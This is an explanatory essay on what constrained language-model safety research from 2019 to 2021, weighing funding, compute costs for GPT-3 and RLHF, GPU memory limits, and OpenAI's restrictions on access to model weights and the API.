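# What constrained language-model safety research in 2019–2021 besides money

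## The research, the people who funded it, and what counts as a constraint

Language-model safety research is work on making text-generating AI systems truthful, hard to misuse and possible to understand. Its early period runs from February 2019, when the AI laboratory OpenAI announced a model called GPT-2, to November 2021, when OpenAI let all developers use the much larger GPT-3. Few people did this work in those years, and some people close to the donors doubted even then that a lack of money was the reason. 80,000 Hours (2018), a nonprofit that gives career advice, judged in December 2018 that skill shortages held back its priority areas more than funding did. It had a stake in that judgment because its own job was to fix skill shortages, and its priority areas included pandemics and institutional reform as well as AI.

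### Models, training and human feedback

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. To write, it picks a word, adds it to the passage and predicts again. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and a "GPT-3-class" model has roughly 100 billion or more. The parameters' values after training are the model's weights. Anyone who holds the weights can inspect the model and retrain it. Someone with only API access sends text to the owner's servers and gets text back without seeing the weights.

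Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, which costs far more, the model learns to predict each next word in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on far less data to change how it behaves. For example, a developer might fine-tune a pretrained model on a collection of summaries so that it learns to summarize.

Pretraining creates a safety problem because it rewards a model for predicting what a person would write next, not for giving good answers. OpenAI pointed out in 2020 that such a model might make up facts when it is unsure, or produce sentences that reflect social bias, because people write such things too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes what the model is rewarded for. OpenAI's 2020 project, which taught models to summarize Reddit posts, illustrates the three steps of RLHF.

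The first step is to collect comparisons. For each one, a person reads a post and two summaries of it, then picks the better summary.

Next comes the reward model, a second model that reads a post and a summary and returns a score, r. OpenAI trained it so that the scores predict the human choices. The probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

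Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

In the last step the language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. OpenAI ran a million rounds of this. The quantity to maximize is the score minus a penalty:

r − β log(π / π₀).

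Here π is the probability that the model now gives to the summary, π₀ is the probability that it gave before this step began, and β sets the weight of the penalty on the difference. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which matters because the reward model only approximates human judgment and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. When OpenAI varied β to optimize the models more strongly for the score, the summaries eventually got worse.

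The method optimizes for whatever score it is given, even a wrong one. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Because the labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

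### From GPT-2 to the end of 2021

OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2. The *Timeline of AI safety* notes that this set off a discussion about what laboratories should disclose. In September 2019, OpenAI published its first RLHF results on language, using the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. GPT-3 and the summarization project followed in 2020, and OpenAI opened the GPT-3 interface in November 2021.

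Human feedback was one of several lines of safety work. Researchers also tested whether models tell the truth. The 2019 project touched on this question when its staff checked summaries of 30 news articles. The pretrained GPT-2 got 6 right and the version with RLHF got 29 right, but the RLHF version had mostly learned to copy sentences from the article, which makes its score less impressive. Other researchers measured social bias in what models write, or studied how people might misuse them, for example to produce propaganda. Interpretability researchers tried to work out what a model's parameters compute. A bias study can be done with only a model's output, but interpretability needs the weights, and RLHF needs both the weights and labelers.

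### How much money there was

Published funding estimates exist for AI safety as a whole. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, gave the field about $40 million in 2019. That was about a tenth of the $416 million they gave to all causes. Most of the $40 million came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, whose grants are large and irregular, so the estimate averages them over 2017 to 2019. It then adds a share of a guessed $30 million a year from other donors. The author made the estimate in early 2020 and calls the figures extremely rough.

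The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that spending on AI safety in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. Hilton, in the 2022 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated around $50 million for the same year, compared with billions spent on making AI more capable.

None of these totals separates out spending on language models, and the grants behind them are hard to divide that way. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year, which is perhaps a quarter of the 2019 estimate. The grant was for general support, at a time when most of OpenAI's work went into advancing AI. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from a seat on OpenAI's board and a say in safety and governance. It is unclear how much of the money reached people working on the safety of language models.

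The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy centre, started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy for five years. If the 2019 estimate counts that money, the grant accounts for $4 million to $18 million of the yearly average, depending on whether the estimate includes only the first year's share or the whole sum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on mathematics and computer science, received $3.75 million over three years according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), and Open Philanthropy listed another $2,652,500 for it in 2019. Subtracting all three recipients' funding from the $40 million leaves roughly $10 million to $24 million for all other AI safety work. A few million dollars specifically for language models seems a fair guess for 2019, though the true figure could be well under $1 million or close to $10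 million.

The totals also leave things out. They count donations, so they miss what companies spent on their own safety staff, and OpenAI had large sources of income besides Open Philanthropy. They miss most university research too. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), an essay by a doctoral student, tries to size that omission. It starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimates the share of their work that bears on the long-term problem:

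relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C and S are the shares of AI research that go to capabilities and to short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that is also short-term safety work, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term. By the essay's estimate, academia contributes about as much as the effective altruists do, even if a unit of this research is counted as 80% less effective than dedicated safety work. The author admits that the inputs are guesses, and one commenter thought the discount should be much larger because hard problems need people who are trying to solve them. Whoever is right, the omission matters for language models because the essay's examples of uncounted work include parts of algorithmic fairness and research on model transparency, the fields that cover bias and interpretability.

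All of these sums look small next to recent funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. That is about ten times the estimate for all effective-altruist donors in 2019.

### What makes a constraint binding

The binding constraint on research is the input that would have added the most research if groups had had one more unit of it and the same amount of everything else. Every group in 2020 would have liked more processors, staff and data, but a shortage of an input does not show that the shortage held research back.

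A hypothetical group has two researchers, and each of its projects needs one researcher for a year and 320 GPU-days. (A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day, and 320 is about what OpenAI used for the RLHF step on its larger summarization model.) The group has 1,600 GPU-days a year, enough for five projects, but only enough researchers to finish two. Doubling its computing would not change that, while hiring a third researcher would let it finish three. People are the binding constraint until the group has five researchers, and computing is the constraint beyond that.

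Real research is less rigid. A clever researcher can often make do with a smaller model, so an extra unit of almost any input helps a little, and the question is how much. The units also differ, because a GPU-day can't be compared directly with a year of someone's work. For inputs that are for sale, it is fair to compare equal amounts of spending, such as $100,000 on computing and $100,000 on salary. For inputs that aren't for sale, the best available unit is the smallest realistic increase, such as one more university group with the weights of a large model. These comparisons are crude, so small differences between inputs should be ignored.

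What counts as a constraint also depends on the organization and the period considered. The same extra processors had different value to OpenAI, which held GPT-3's weights, than to a university, which did not. Money can turn students into senior researchers over ten years, but less than three years passed between GPT-2's release and the end of 2021.

A second distinction is between costs, which a funder can meet by paying, and gates, which depend on something other than payment. For example, the owner of a model has to agree to share it, a student has to gain years of experience, or a researcher has to decide that the problem is worth working on. Funders faced gates too. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), a report on $394,200 in grants, announces two new managers with backgrounds in AI safety. The fund had sought them out because it needed more capacity to evaluate proposals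 in that area.

Paying for human labels produced good data only when researchers also put in their own time. For the 2019 summaries, OpenAI paid for 60,000 comparisons, but the labelers wanted to work quickly and picked whichever summary copied the article. They preferred an article's first three sentences to a summary that a person had written, and the researchers thought they were wrong. Another 60,000 judgments of the same kind would have trained the model to copy more thoroughly. OpenAI concluded that the quality of the data was the limiting factor. For the 2020 project, it paid about 80 contractors, and its researchers spent a good deal of their own time reading summaries to settle what a good one was. They then held video calls with the labelers and kept checking whether the two sides agreed.

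Five things could plausibly have been the binding constraint. The first is computing power, because experiments on large models took more processors than most groups outside the big laboratories could get. The second is access, because the companies that trained the largest models kept the weights, and outsiders could at best send in text and read the output. The third is the scarcity of skilled people, especially those who knew machine learning, cared about safety and could supervise others. The fourth is human labels, which were slow to collect and, as happened in 2019, easy to collect badly. The fifth is that many people who could have worked on the safety of language models chose other problems. If that choice was the real limit, some of the other shortages may have held back very little, since a group with no plans to study language models has no use for their weights.

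## The view that computing power was the limit

The people who thought computing power was the limit mostly worked in universities. They argued that researchers often could not test good ideas because the tests needed machines that only a few companies had. They were usually talking about language research in general, but their argument also covers safety work because it used the same models and processors.

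### The case from the universities

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum made this argument in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), published the year GPT-2 was released. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They wrote that a decade earlier, most people in the field could train their models on a laptop or an ordinary server. By 2019 the most accurate models came largely from companies, which had the processors. They warned that researchers without these processors would have to drop good ideas, and that grants would go to groups that were already rich. They thought renting from a cloud company was a poor solution, because universities that pooled their money to buy hardware would pay about half as much and still own the machines afterwards. They proposed a government-funded computing centre for all academics.

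Their most useful evidence comes from the logs of an earlier project of Strubell's, a program for analysing sentences, the paper on which had won a best-paper award. Training the program once cost $52 to $175 at cloud prices. But the team tried many different settings, so the whole project took 4,789 training runs over about six months. Those runs used 9,998 GPU-days, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running continuously over that period, and would have cost $103,000 to $350,000 in the cloud. The price of a final run is therefore a bad guide to the price of the research that led to it.

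In July 2021 a working group of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body, surveyed researchers. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 312 people. In the year before the survey, 57.4% of them had been unable to run experiments that were important for one of their projects because they lacked computing power, while 36.2% had had no such trouble.

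The survey's reports of particular experiments that people had wanted to run but couldn't are better evidence than a general wish for more processors, but they don't show that computing power was the binding constraint. The survey did not ask anyone to weigh computing power against staff or data, and people with a grievance about computing power were probably more likely to respond. The survey may also have understated the problem, because someone who had given up on large models years before would have had no blocked experiment to report.

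GPUs were very unevenly distributed. Of the 229 survey respondents who gave a number, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 had more than 100 each and together held 85.6% of all the GPUs in the survey. A group with eight GPUs could still do useful work. By 2021 it could train a version of BERT, a Google language model with a few hundred million parameters, in a day. Fine-tuning a similar model on about 400,000 sentences took around seven minutes on one GPU.

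Lee and colleagues' survey found no evidence that industry in general had more computing power than universities, but *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found a large gap. In papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Both results could be right. A few huge clusters can raise an average without giving the typical company researcher much more computing power, and the survey was small enough to miss a moderate difference. Its respondents at large companies reported more GPUs than the heads of academic groups did, but the difference could have been due to chance.

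The clearest change is among the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at 650 notable machine-learning models and selected those in the top quarter for computing used at the time. Universities built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Academics may have partly chosen this, since they have wider interests than companies and many of those need little computing. They also adapted by studying released models such as BERT, whose weights Google had made public. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. But Besiroglu and colleagues worried that outsiders would be less able to scrutinize the most influential models. They wanted publicly funded computing to go first to work that companies might neglect, including interpretability and safety.

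### What it cost to train GPT-3

Anyone can estimate how much computing a pretraining run takes from the size of the model and the amount of text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the 6 in the formula. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). Training then has to work backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or another 4. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it usually accounts for less than 10% of the total.

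OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had taken tens of petaflop/s-days, and T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, had taken 382.

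Turning operations into dollars requires two more numbers, and the published estimates for GPT-3 differ because nobody outside knew either of them:

cost = (operations ÷ operations per GPU-hour) × price per GPU-hour.

The low estimate comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a blog post by Li for Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li assumed that a V100, the type of GPU that OpenAI used, performs 28 trillion operations a second, so training GPT-3 on one V100 would take 355 years. At $1.50 an hour, the lowest price Li could find for a three-year reservation, that comes to $4.6 million.

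The high estimate comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site, which put the training cost at more than $12 million when OpenAI launched the GPT-3 interface in June 2020. It gave no derivation, but the figure is easy to reach with different assumptions. Strubell and colleagues had listed prices of up to $2.48 an hour for renting a GPU without a commitment. At that price and 18 trillion operations a second, training costs $12 million. Neither speed is obviously wrong. A V100 can in theory reach 125 trillion operations a second with its specialized circuits, but real training runs fall well short of that, by an amount that depends on the programmers' skill.

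Estimates for the earlier models were calculated in a similar way. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training GPT-2 cost $12,902 to $43,008, based on a report that it took 168 hours on 32 of Google's own AI chips, at $2.40 to $8 per chip-hour. In *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020) estimated that one training run of T5-11B cost well above $1.3 million at list prices. They worked at AI21 Labs, which trained its own models, and had access to its internal figures.

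| Model | Parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Estimated cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | tens | $13,000–43,000 (Strubell and colleagues) |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 382 | over $1.3 million (Sharir and colleagues) |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3,640 | $4.6 million (Li); over $12 million (VentureBeat) |

At T5-11B's cost per operation, GPT-3 would have cost about $12.4 million. That is close to VentureBeat's figure, though the match may be a coincidence.

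*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower estimate because it measures how much value the hardware lost while a developer was using it. By that measure, the hardware for GPT-3 cost about $4 million over the model's whole development, including experiments. Across the models studied, cloud prices gave figures about twice as high for the final training run. A company that owns its machines, or has a private deal like the one OpenAI had with Microsoft, pays less than an ordinary cloud customer. The ordinary customer's price is the relevant one for the argument about universities. A university that wanted a cluster for a few months would not have signed a three-year contract, so its bill would probably have been nearer to $12 million than to $4.6 million.

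Even $4.6 million was more than a tenth of the roughly $40 million that effective-altruist donors gave to all AI safety work in 2019. OpenAI could not repeat the run at will either. A bug in its filtering software left some test material in GPT-3's training text, which spoiled several planned tests. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues left those results out of the paper. Computing power was therefore a limit for anyone who wanted to pretrain a GPT-3-class model for a safety experiment, even a group with excellent staff.

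### The reply that fine-tuning was cheap

Few safety researchers needed to pretrain anything that large. In April 2020, Sharir and colleagues recorded the argument that companies like Google could pretrain large models and publish them, and everyone else could fine-tune them at a much lower cost.

OpenAI's figures support this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. The paper came out just after the period, but OpenAI did most of the work while the GPT-3 interface still had a waitlist. OpenAI first fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter model on examples that people had written, which took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. The version with RLHF took 60. Since 3,640 petaflop/s-days cost $4.6 million by Li's estimate, those two runs would have cost about $6,200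 and $76,000, or about $16,000 and $198,000 at VentureBeat's figure. Labelers preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

The earlier summarization project cost even less. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) needed about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement-learning step on their 6.7-billion-parameter model, which comes to $11,500 to $23,000 at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They still listed the time and cost of producing the final models as a limitation, and gave the 320 GPU-days as their main example.

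All of these are final runs, and experiments multiply the computing by an amount that is hard to estimate. Strubell's project needed thousands of runs, but they were tiny. Sharir and colleagues allowed a modest 20 runs for a full project, which raised their estimate for a model of GPT-2's size from $80,000 to $1.6 million. Developers of the very largest models do most of their experiments on small ones, and Cottier and colleagues put the total computing for one of the largest models at only 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their data and computing, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost, but did not say what fraction.

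A multiplier between 2 and 20 seems reasonable for RLHF. A project like the summarization one would have needed between $23,000 and $460,000 of computing, and one like InstructGPT between $150,000 and $1.5 million. For comparison, Cottier and colleagues use a median of $330,000 for a year of a researcher's or engineer's time at a leading laboratory, including shares and overheads. Computing was therefore a small expense next to staff at the lower end, but at the upper end it cost about as much as employing several people for a year.

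Computing power probably did not limit fine-tuning research at OpenAI. The company had just used 3,640 petaflop/s-days on one model, and the RLHF run took 1.6% of that. A safety team inside the company still had to compete with other teams for processors, and the total does not show how OpenAI divided them up. But the company could have done a good deal more of this research if it had wanted to.

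This much computing was harder for a university group to get, but perhaps not impossible. The 320 GPU-days would have taken 40 days on eight GPUs, and most of the people in Lee and colleagues' survey had fewer than eight. But Strubell's project had used about 31 times as many GPU-days. That comparison is rough, because OpenAI did not say which GPUs it used for the summaries, and they were probably faster than Strubell's. Still, some university groups were already using this much computing. A grant of $100,000 would have paid for four to eight runs like the summarization one, enough for a modest project if the group could get a suitable model.

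Research on a model's outputs needed much less computing power. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 takes only a few cents' worth of electricity. For each prompt in their bias tests, they generated 800 passages of about 50 tokens, which is less than 100 pages. Outsiders had to pay more than the price of the electricity, but processing would not have been the main expense of a study of this kind.

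The reply does not cover experiments on pretraining itself. Ouyang and colleagues mention one from 2021, in which Ngo and others removed documents likely to teach harmful language from the training text. The resulting models wrote less harmful text and were slightly worse at predicting language. Testing such a filter requires pretraining one model with it and another without it, so at GPT-3's size the experiment would have cost at least $9 million. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions of GPT-3, including one with 1.3 billion parameters, using 27.5 petaflop/s-days, and one with 125 million, using 2.6. At Li's price, those runs cost about $35,000 and $3,300. A donor could easily have funded a series of filtering experiments on models of that size, though the results might not have carried over to larger ones.

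### Why a small bill still needed a cluster

The dollar figures for fine-tuning apply only if a researcher could buy computing in any quantity, and for the largest models, limited GPU memory prevented this. A GPU works on numbers held in its own memory, and in 2020 the largest GPUs had 48 gigabytes (GB) or less. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes up 2 bytes, the weights alone fill 350 GB. The V100 came with up to 32 GB, so just running the model took at least 11 of them. Even a server with eight of the newer A100 GPUs, at 40 GB each, had 30 GB too little memory.

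Training takes several times as much memory as running the model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with a standard algorithm called Adam, which keeps extra numbers for every parameter. In the usual arrangement these are:

- the weight itself (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which is the direction in which the weight should change (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the weight, so that very small changes don't get lost in rounding (4 bytes)
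- a running average of past gradients (4 bytes)
- a running average of their squares (4 bytes)

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for 175 billion parameters. This would fill the memory of 88 V100s, without counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

The supervised InstructGPT run that cost $6,200 amounts to 175 GPU-days at Li's speed of 28 trillion operations a second. Eight GPUs would have needed about three weeks, but a group with that many could not have started the run with ordinary methods, because the model would not fit in memory. A group with 88 GPUs could have finished in two days. Of the 229 people who told Lee and colleagues how many GPUs they had, only 15 had more than 100. A group could in principle rent them. Lambda charged $12 an hour for a machine with eight V100s, so eleven machines cost $132 an hour, but the renter had to make them work together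 on a single run.

Dividing a model among many GPUs is difficult. Brown and colleagues divided GPT-3 in two ways at once. They gave different layers of the network to different groups of GPUs, and each group passed its results to the next. They also split the large multiplications within a layer among several GPUs, whose results then had to be combined. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the GPUs exchange results repeatedly for every batch of text. If the connections are slow or the work is badly divided, expensive processors sit idle. OpenAI trained on a Microsoft cluster with especially fast connections, which eleven rented servers would not necessarily have had.

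RLHF made the problem worse because it uses several models at once. The summarization project trained the language model and a second network of the same size that learned to predict the reward. It also used the reward model and a fixed copy of the starting model for calculating the penalty. With 6.7 billion parameters each, the two networks in training need about 107 GB apiece and the other two about 13 GB apiece, or roughly 241 GB in total if everything stays on the GPUs. A very good university server with eight of the larger V100s had 256 GB, so it could just about have held the models, with little memory left to use them. A cheaper server could not have held them.

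There were ways to save memory, but Besiroglu and colleagues describe the software for training at this scale as immature and often custom-made. Hardware also failed during long runs, and someone had to repair it by hand. Companies had engineers for this, but a doctoral student at a university usually worked alone or in a small team, and learning to run a cluster took time away from research. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, thanked four people for training and evaluating their pretrained models, more than half a dozen for computing infrastructure, and another for writing fast GPU code. Even so, OpenAI said in VentureBeat that many of its own teams used the new interface so they could concentrate on machine learning instead of "distributed systems problems".

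For this reason, the value of extra computing depended heavily on how much a group already had. A university lab with four GPUs could do noticeably more with eight if it worked on models of up to about a billion parameters. The same four extra GPUs were no help in fine-tuning a GPT-3-class model, which required a cluster, someone who could run it, and access to the weights. Money could buy the processors fairly quickly, but a university had few engineers to run them. A donor might have missed this by looking only at the $6,200 and concluding that money was no obstacle, or by looking at the cluster and concluding that money was the only one.

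### How far the price has fallen

The kind of computing GPT-3 needed has become much cheaper. Cottier and colleagues use an estimate that the performance of AI processors per dollar grows by about 38% a year. At that rate, it grew roughly sevenfold between 2020 and 2026, which would cut Li's figure of $4.6 million to about $650,000. The real drop is probably larger, because the estimate leaves out the gains from less precise number formats. Meta paid about $2 million for the main training run of its own GPT-3-sized model in 2022.

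The price of using a model has fallen much faster than that. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the price per token at a fixed level of performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. The rate also varies widely by test, and the paper cites yearly falls in cost of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another.

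These are prices for running models. The cost of training the most advanced ones has risen. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 and reached about $40 million for GPT-4's final training run, counting only hardware wear and electricity. But researchers no longer need to train such a model, or own a cluster, to study a capable one. In 2020 a researcher needed eleven V100s just to load GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a single consumer GPU were a year or less behind the most advanced models.

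## The view that access to the models was the limit

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so even a university with enough GPUs for the model could not run it. From June 2020 to November 2021, OpenAI also decided who could use the model through its API. People who saw access as the limit thought these decisions shut out researchers who already had the skill and the money for a study. Biderman, of the open-source research group EleutherAI, later told the US Senate that OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the technology's capabilities, limitations and biases.

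### From staged release to open sign-up

OpenAI's caution began with GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's staged release. OpenAI published the weights of the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, then the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Between releases, its staff watched for people using the smaller models to produce fake news or spam, and found some talk of misuse on public forums but very little action. Outsiders were also copying the model. Students at Brown University published one similar to GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who co-founded EleutherAI the following year, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind.

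Four organizations worked with OpenAI during the staged release of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people fall for machine-written disinformation, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. Partners signed an agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface to it, or did both.

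The agreement was free but demanding. A partner could use the model only for approved purposes, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited while OpenAI's was "significantly limited", an imbalance that university lawyers might well have resisted. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, which Solaiman and colleagues listed as a problem for anyone who wanted to share models with many groups.

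OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. It launched the API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial for selected users (OpenAI, 2020). The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the beta as free for two months. By 18 September, OpenAI also had an academic access program, starting with "a very limited number of researchers". It reported tens of thousands of applicants and gave priority to research on fairness and representation. The first academic partners with results were the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

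The count of academic applicants may include software developers, because four days later OpenAI (2020) reported "tens of thousands of applications" for the API as a whole. Tens of thousands of academics would also have been a large share of the computer scientists working on AI in universities. Applying took little effort, and most applicants probably were not planning a safety study. Even so, if one in a hundred was, OpenAI had hundreds of such requests and was admitting a handful.

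Developers got access faster than academics did. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of developers were using the API by March 2021, and that it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. It is unclear how many of these developers were researchers, but if OpenAI could serve this many customers, it could probably have served a few hundred more academics. Checking their applications would have taken staff time, which OpenAI chose to spend elsewhere.

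Fine-tuning came later, although OpenAI had advertised it at the launch along with learning from human feedback. Around July 2021, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release* opened it to everyone with an API account, but only for three smaller models, Ada, Babbage and Curie. Users who wanted to fine-tune Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter model, had to fill in a form, and OpenAI asked academics to email it. OpenAI opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to all customers on 14 December 2021, according to its *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021).

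OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021, letting any developer in a supported country sign up and start at once. It said new safeguards, such as a free content filter, had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). Peter Welinder, a vice president of the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) that the rate of misuse so far had been "really, really low". The new rules still banned users from knowingly generating political campaign material or misleading text. Read literally, they would have barred researchers from generating propaganda to study it, although OpenAI added that it worked with researchers on such harms.

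### What each kind of access allowed

| Access to GPT-3 | Who had it | Work it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Selected users from June 2020; anyone in a supported country from November 2021 | Tests of bias, toxicity, truthfulness and misuse |
| Output probabilities | The same users | Measuring how likely a particular answer is |
| Fine-tuning through the API | Smaller models from mid-2021; all customers from December 2021 | Training on examples the researcher supplies |
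| Weights | OpenAI, and Microsoft under a licence | Interpretability and new training methods |

Text output was enough for a good study of bias. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and counted the continuations that contained violent words. There were 66. The uncertainty in such a count comes from the standard error,

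√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the observed share and n the number of samples. Here it is about 0.047, so the true rate was probably between 57% and 75%. That is precise enough, since the rate for Christians was around 15%.

Rare behaviour is harder to find this way. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Output probabilities help because the API could report how likely the model was to produce each token, and multiplying these figures gives the probability of a whole sentence:

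P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × …

One query then replaces thousands of samples, but only if the researcher already knows which sentence to look for. Such a query would not have found the violent stories in Abid and colleagues' study, because their weapons and settings varied.

The API also limited what the same study could examine. Earlier researchers had measured bias by inspecting a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it. Abid and colleagues had no access to GPT-3's embeddings, so they prompted it to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", and it produced "terrorist" 23% of the time. This test shows bias in the model's output, which is what matters to a user, but not where the association is in the model or how to remove it. Their remedy also relied only on the prompt. Putting a sentence such as "Muslims are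 hard-working" before it cut violent continuations to 20% for the best six adjectives, and tended to steer the story towards whatever the adjective suggested.

OpenAI could change the model itself, with mixed results. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the test on InstructGPT and found only a weak bias. But violent continuations became several times more common when they replaced the names of religions with typical first names, and ChatGPT had a much stronger bias with either kind of prompt. Outsiders could therefore test OpenAI's repairs through the API and find faults in them, but could not attempt their own.

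Users could correct some of a model's behavior by fine-tuning it through the API. They uploaded pairs of prompts and good answers, and OpenAI trained a copy of the model on them. From mid-2021, a group with good examples could therefore have tried something like the first stage of InstructGPT on the smaller models. RLHF requires more control, and the service had no setting for the reward or the penalty. An outsider could have approximated RLHF by sampling many answers, scoring them with a separate reward model and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones. But the service could not fine-tune a model a second time, so every new round had to start from the original model. In an interview, Weights & Biases' *Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3*, Welinder said that developers wanted "one button" and researchers wanted to adjust the parameters.

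*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) most clearly illustrates what weights added, because it used both API access and model weights. The study gave several models the first halves of sentences from the web and scored the continuations with an automated toxicity detector. When the prompt was harmless, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of producing something toxic at least once in 25 tries, and the smallest GPT-2 had a 48% chance. The researchers then tried to reduce the toxicity, but only in GPT-2, whose weights they had.

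Blocking a list of bad words only lowered the 48% to 43%, and an API user could have imitated this by discarding outputs that contained those words. The two most effective methods both needed access to the model's weights. Further pretraining on non-toxic text lowered the figure to 23%, and PPLM, which alters the model's internal activity as it writes, lowered it to 17%. The researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, however, which may have lowered its figure.

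This supports the access view less than it might seem to. Gehman and colleagues chose a small GPT-2 for these experiments, although OpenAI had already published one twelve times its size. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, and they cut the number of prompts for it because of their computing budget. Even with GPT-3's weights, they could hardly have run the same experiments on that model. They also examined GPT-2's training text and found that 4.3% of the documents were toxic. Neither an API account nor the weights would have given them that text.

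### How outsiders got in

Gehman and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, got access through the academic program and thank two OpenAI employees by name. McGuffie and Newhouse, who wrote *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), also got access through the program. They worked at CTEC, which had been a GPT-2 partner the year before. Abid and colleagues, at Stanford and McMaster, write that OpenAI had released the API to selected researchers and developers. Their acknowledgements don't mention the academic program, so they may have had ordinary beta accounts.

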